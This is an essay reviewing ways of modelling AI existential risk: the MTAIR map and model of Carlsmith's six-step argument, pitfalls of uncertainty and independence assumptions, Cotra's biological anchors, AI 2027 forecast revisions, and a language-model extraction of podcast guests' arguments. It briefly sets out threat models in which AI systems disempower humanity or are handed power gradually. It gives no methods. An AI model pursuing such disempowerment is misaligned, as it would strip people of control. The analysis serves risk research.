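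The team planned to fill in the nodes with experts' estimates. A computer would then simulate many possible worlds and count how often each disaster occurred, and users could replace any estimate with their own. But the team realised that two experts might give different probabilities only because they understood a term differently. So it developed an exercise in which experts sort cards labelled with terms into groups and explain their choices. When it described the exercise, the team had tried it only on its own members.

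By 2022 the project had therefore produced a detailed map and a first version of the software, but no forecast. The map was still useful because it brought scattered debates together and let people who disagreed point to the node or arrow they thought was wrong.

### From a map to a working model

The project later built a smaller model that does produce numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this model. The model uses Carlsmith's 2021 argument, which splits the risk into six steps.

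| Step, given the ones above | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 21% |
| People deploy unsafe versions, which do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Those systems go on to disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
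| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Open Philanthropy had asked a group of reviewers to estimate the same six steps, and a user of the model can choose any of their estimates or enter new ones. The reviewers' median result was 9.15%. The model also fits a curve to their answers, which implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%.

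Some reviewers didn't accept Carlsmith's steps, so the spread of answers from his model doesn't include them. This is a serious gap, because someone who rejects the steps may disagree more deeply than anyone who accepts them but assigns unusual probabilities to them.

The model also lets users include reasons for doubt that don't fit any of the steps, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. Users give these considerations a probability and a weight. In a simple weighted average, someone who gets 9% from the six steps and 1% from the other considerations, and gives the steps three times the weight, ends up at 7%. With equal weights, which participants in a workshop on the model preferred, the result is 5%. The weights are explicit, which is an improvement on most arguments about AI, but the model doesn't help users choose them.

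Workshop participants also found a problem with one step, which defines serious damage as about a trillion dollars' worth. That definition suits a sudden attack but fits badly with a quiet takeover in which people willingly hand over more and more power. They also noticed that the model treats alignment as either hard or not, although some developers might build safe systems while others build unsafe ones. People often find problems like these only when they have to enter a number.

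The model's builders hope that this kind of work can bring opposing sides together. They cite a dispute about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock, a model refocused the discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan, which California then made law. This is encouraging, but nobody knows what would have happened without that model. The organisations also had to agree only on what to do, not on the chance of something that has never happened.

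### Why MTAIR was hard to keep current

The master's thesis estimates that the MTAIR team needed 200 to 400 hours of expert time to formalise each argument by hand, or five to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Influential new arguments about AI appear much faster than this. According to the thesis, updating a finished model meant rebuilding most of it.

Limited funding and software licensing made this harder. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for only one year, and team members from outside the laboratory started as volunteers. The team used Analytica, whose free edition can edit models of up to 101 objects. The model of Carlsmith's argument has about 150, so extending it required a paid licence. An expert whose argument was in the model might well have needed help to correct it.

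Forecasters have tried to save effort by modelling less. In a conditional tree, experts choose a few events that would change their forecast a lot and estimate the risk given each possible outcome. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that questions chosen this way were nine times as informative as ordinary questions from forecasting platforms. A tree of three questions is also much easier to update than a map with dozens of nodes.

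### How uncertainty can make a model misleading

Carlsmith's estimates are single numbers, but most people would be unsure of their own estimates. The model can represent that uncertainty by replacing each number with a range. When its builders did this with Carlsmith's estimates and widened the ranges, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The pseudonymous writer Froolow had found a similar effect and concluded that the risk was lower than people thought, though it would be odd if knowing less about AI made it safer.

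As a simpler example, suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and someone gives each a 50% chance. The risk is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Now suppose they think the right figure for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. In a typical case, three steps get 10% and three get 90%, and the risk is only 0.07%. In a few cases, nearly all the steps get 90%, and the risk is much higher. The average across all cases is still 1.6%.

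The average is the right number to use for a decision about AI, and the extra uncertainty doesn't change it. The uncertainty can also make the risk look misleadingly high. If six things all have to go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 98.4%. Adding the same uncertainty raises the median risk to 99.93% but leaves the average at 98.4%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* contrasts this with a question about alien civilisations, where the effect is real. If astronomers multiply several uncertain factors to estimate how many civilisations exist in our galaxy, the average may be large because the galaxy is full of life in a few of the possible scenarios. But to judge whether we are alone, we need the probability that the number is below one, and greater uncertainty about the factors raises that probability.

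The model's builders also treat the six inputs as independent, though they say the inputs probably aren't. This assumption can affect the result far more than the choice between a median and an average. If the right figures in the six-step example were equally likely to be all 10% or all 90%, the average risk would be about 27%, not the 1.6% found by assuming independence.

### The biological anchors forecast

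Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was for several years the most detailed model of when transformative AI would arrive. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much more money developers would spend.

The least accurate input turned out to be the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two to three years. The only available study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, and she chose a slower rate for transformative AI. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models.

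An example with made-up numbers shows how much an error like this can matter. Suppose that in 2020 the training is a million times too expensive, so its cost relative to budgets must halve about 20 times. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets together halve it once a year.

| Halving time for algorithms | Halvings a year in total | Affordable after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.4 | 14 years |
| 16 months | 1.75 | 11 years |
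| 8 months | 2.5 | 8 years |

Using the published figure without adjusting it would have helped but would still have given too late a date.

Because the report listed its inputs, other people could find the one that was wrong, which they can't do with a forecast based on a general impression. But some readers have wondered whether the inputs determined Cotra's answer. They think the 2050s may have seemed a respectable date in 2020, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, another input might have shifted to compensate. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, for several reasons that she said came more from further thought and discussion than from events. So a reasonable person could have set other inputs differently too.

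The main reply to this suspicion is that she had little freedom over the most important input, because there was only one study to draw on. That seems a good defence of that input, but someone's sense of a reasonable answer could still have affected the others. A published model doesn't include the values its author tried and rejected. Modellers could deal with this by writing down their inputs before they look at the result.

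### How the AI 2027 forecasts changed

*AI 2027* has revised its forecasts several times, and its models show why. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its forecast was for a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story, according to 80,000 Hours. The table lists the main changes since then.

| Revision | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | They added a missing factor: improvements get harder to find as AI gets better | Dates 1–2 years later |
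| April 2026 | The length of tasks AI can complete now doubled every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | They preferred a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers | Dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | They estimated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times | A Superhuman AI Researcher expected in 2027 |

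The April change came largely from a measurement, so a reader who distrusts METR's tasks can discount it. The missing factor is more worrying. Varying the model's inputs would never have revealed it, because it wasn't one of them. Suppose that AI triples the amount of research a company can do, but each improvement now takes twice as much research as before. The company then makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, while a model without the second effect would predict three times.

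A modeller who changes two inputs at once can't always say how much each contributed. If someone doubles the third and fifth of Carlsmith's estimates from 40% to 80%, the estimated risk rises from about 5% to about 21%. Whichever change they make first adds 5 percentage points, and the other adds 10. A fair record would therefore give the effect of each change alone and of both together.

### Extracting arguments from a podcast

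Language models can now do some of this work without help from the people whose arguments they record. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests said about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews that often last two or three hours. It uses nearly all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

They treat an argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and sort premises into five types. The examples below paraphrase statements by guests.

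| Type of premise | Example | Share the speakers left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A perpetual motion machine is impossible | 9% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 5% |
| Cause | A personal AI assistant will block attempts to manipulate its owner | 32% |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence forever means building a perpetual safety machine | 40% |
| Value | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI | 43% |

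Three operators connect the premises. Combination joins premises that work together. Implication links premises to what follows from them. Valuation attaches a judgement to a claim, as in "AI will replace many workers, and this would be bad."

Three language models do the extraction. DeepSeek and Claude work separately, and GPT-4.1 compares their answers with the source and writes the final version. The models first summarise what each guest said about AI. They then list the guest's conclusions, find the premises and connect them. A conventional program checks that the result follows the rules and sends it back if it doesn't.

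This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. A typical argument had five premises, and the longest had fifteen. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with an average of 5.85 compared to 5.47.

### Where the guests disagreed

To find the sources of disagreement, Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. They used models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and the models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. For those pairs, they used the models to search for the conflicting premises. They called a conflict a root if settling another conflict wouldn't resolve it.

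| Type | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two-thirds of the root conflicts, much more than their share of the premises. Disputes over jobs were similar, except that forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root conflicts. In disputes about AI companions, people seemed to disagree more about values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few conclusions to be sure.

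One pair is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks the dangers are exaggerated and that developers can handle them gradually, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever. The models found seven conflicts between their views, of which three were roots. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people will find countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies.

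This is a clear and useful account of the dispute, but the last two roots may be one. In both, LeCun's claim conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. If they agreed about whether people could recover from an AI disaster, both conflicts might disappear. The models classified one conflict as causal and the other as factual, so if such overlaps are common, they affect the percentages as well as the number of roots.

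The large number of pairs can also make the results look more precise than they are. All 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions, so one guest's conclusion can appear in around a hundred pairs. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error. Even with this allowance, causal claims were overrepresented by 6 to 17 percentage points and forecasts by 11 to 19, so the main result looks fairly solid for these guests.

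### What the extraction can get wrong

Two doctoral students, trained by one of the researchers, checked part of the work. They extracted arguments from 30 summaries themselves before judging the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. The researchers improved the system, and by June 2026 both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same 30 summaries without reservation. Neither student found anything made up.

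The students worked from summaries that language models had written, not from the interviews. If a summary dropped a qualification, as chatbots' summaries of research often do, the students had no way to notice. Accepting a plausible chain is also easier than producing the same one independently. The check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the later search for conflicts. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on exactly which premises it involved 60% of the time.

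Unstated premises are harder to check because nobody said them. The models infer them by assuming that the speaker's argument makes sense. For instance, they attributed to Yampolskiy the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely, which he would probably accept. But if a speaker's argument has a real gap, the models will fill it with a premise and make the speaker look more consistent than they were. Only the speaker can confirm such a premise, but the method is attractive mainly because it doesn't require asking the speakers.

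The sample is narrow. Fridman chooses the guests, many of them scientists and technology executives, and they are talking to a general audience. The researchers also compare arguments from different years as if the speakers were answering each other. For example, on jobs they pair Sam Altman in episode 367 with the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54. Some apparent disagreements about the future may exist only because one person spoke years before the other.

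Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether any premise is true. LeCun's chain includes the claim that language models give little help with making biological weapons beyond what a search engine provides. The system labels this a factual premise, and would still do so if a later model made the claim false. The researchers also count how many guests rely on each causal story, which measures how popular the story is among the guests, not how likely it is. The most common pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people, came from 12 speakers.

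The researchers note that the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also traced the disagreement to causal beliefs and forecasts rather than moral values. The two studies agree only in part, because the collaboration also found signs that the two sides reason differently about what counts as good evidence, and the podcast study has no separate category for this. It classifies disputes about whether some kind of evidence justifies a belief as disputes about values. But a general distrust of long theoretical arguments would probably show up as many separate conflicts over causes and forecasts, as it might for LeCun and Yampolskiy.

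### Keeping them up to date and checking them

Suppose METR corrects its estimate and says that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2. With the argument map, someone has to rewrite one line and reread the claims next to it. This takes a few minutes, but the map doesn't show how much less likely the main claim has become. With a probability model that has an input for the estimate, someone changes that input and runs the model again, which is the quickest update of all. Otherwise, they may have to rebuild part of the model, as the MTAIR team would often have had to.

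An extraction system can process new interviews with little human effort, but when its output changes, users can't be sure why. Koçak and colleagues adjusted their instructions over many rounds to suit particular language models, and they warn that other models would need the same work. When companies replace those models, the system may find different conflicts in the same interviews. Researchers can test for this by first running the new version on the old interviews.

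The early stages of such a system can go badly wrong. In the master's thesis, a language model's first attempts to turn an argument into a network got about half the nodes subtly wrong and pointed several arrows backward. The probabilities had no clear connection to the text, and repeated runs gave different structures. Extracting the structure first and the probabilities afterwards gave better results. The later *Discussion* chapter still takes seriously the objection that automatic extraction misses nuance. Its example is a sentence saying that current methods might solve alignment, but that technical solutions alone seem insufficient because of economic incentives. A system has to record both the possibility and the doubt, and determine how the incentives connect them.

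People make mistakes of this kind too, and when an argument uses numbers, some are easy to catch by checking the arithmetic. The main text of *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument, and its footnotes list a different six. The chapter gives the overall probability as about 5%, but the first list multiplies to 6.4% and the second to 4.5%, and neither list matches Carlsmith's own estimates. It is much harder to notice when a model wrongly treats two inputs as independent or leaves out a factor.

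A map is the easiest of the three for an ordinary reader to check, provided each claim links to its source passage, so the reader can see whether the author said it. Extracted arguments should have the same links and clearly mark unstated premises. For a model, readers also need the reason for each number and the version history, because a forecast that moved by two years might reflect a new measurement, a corrected mistake or a change of mind.
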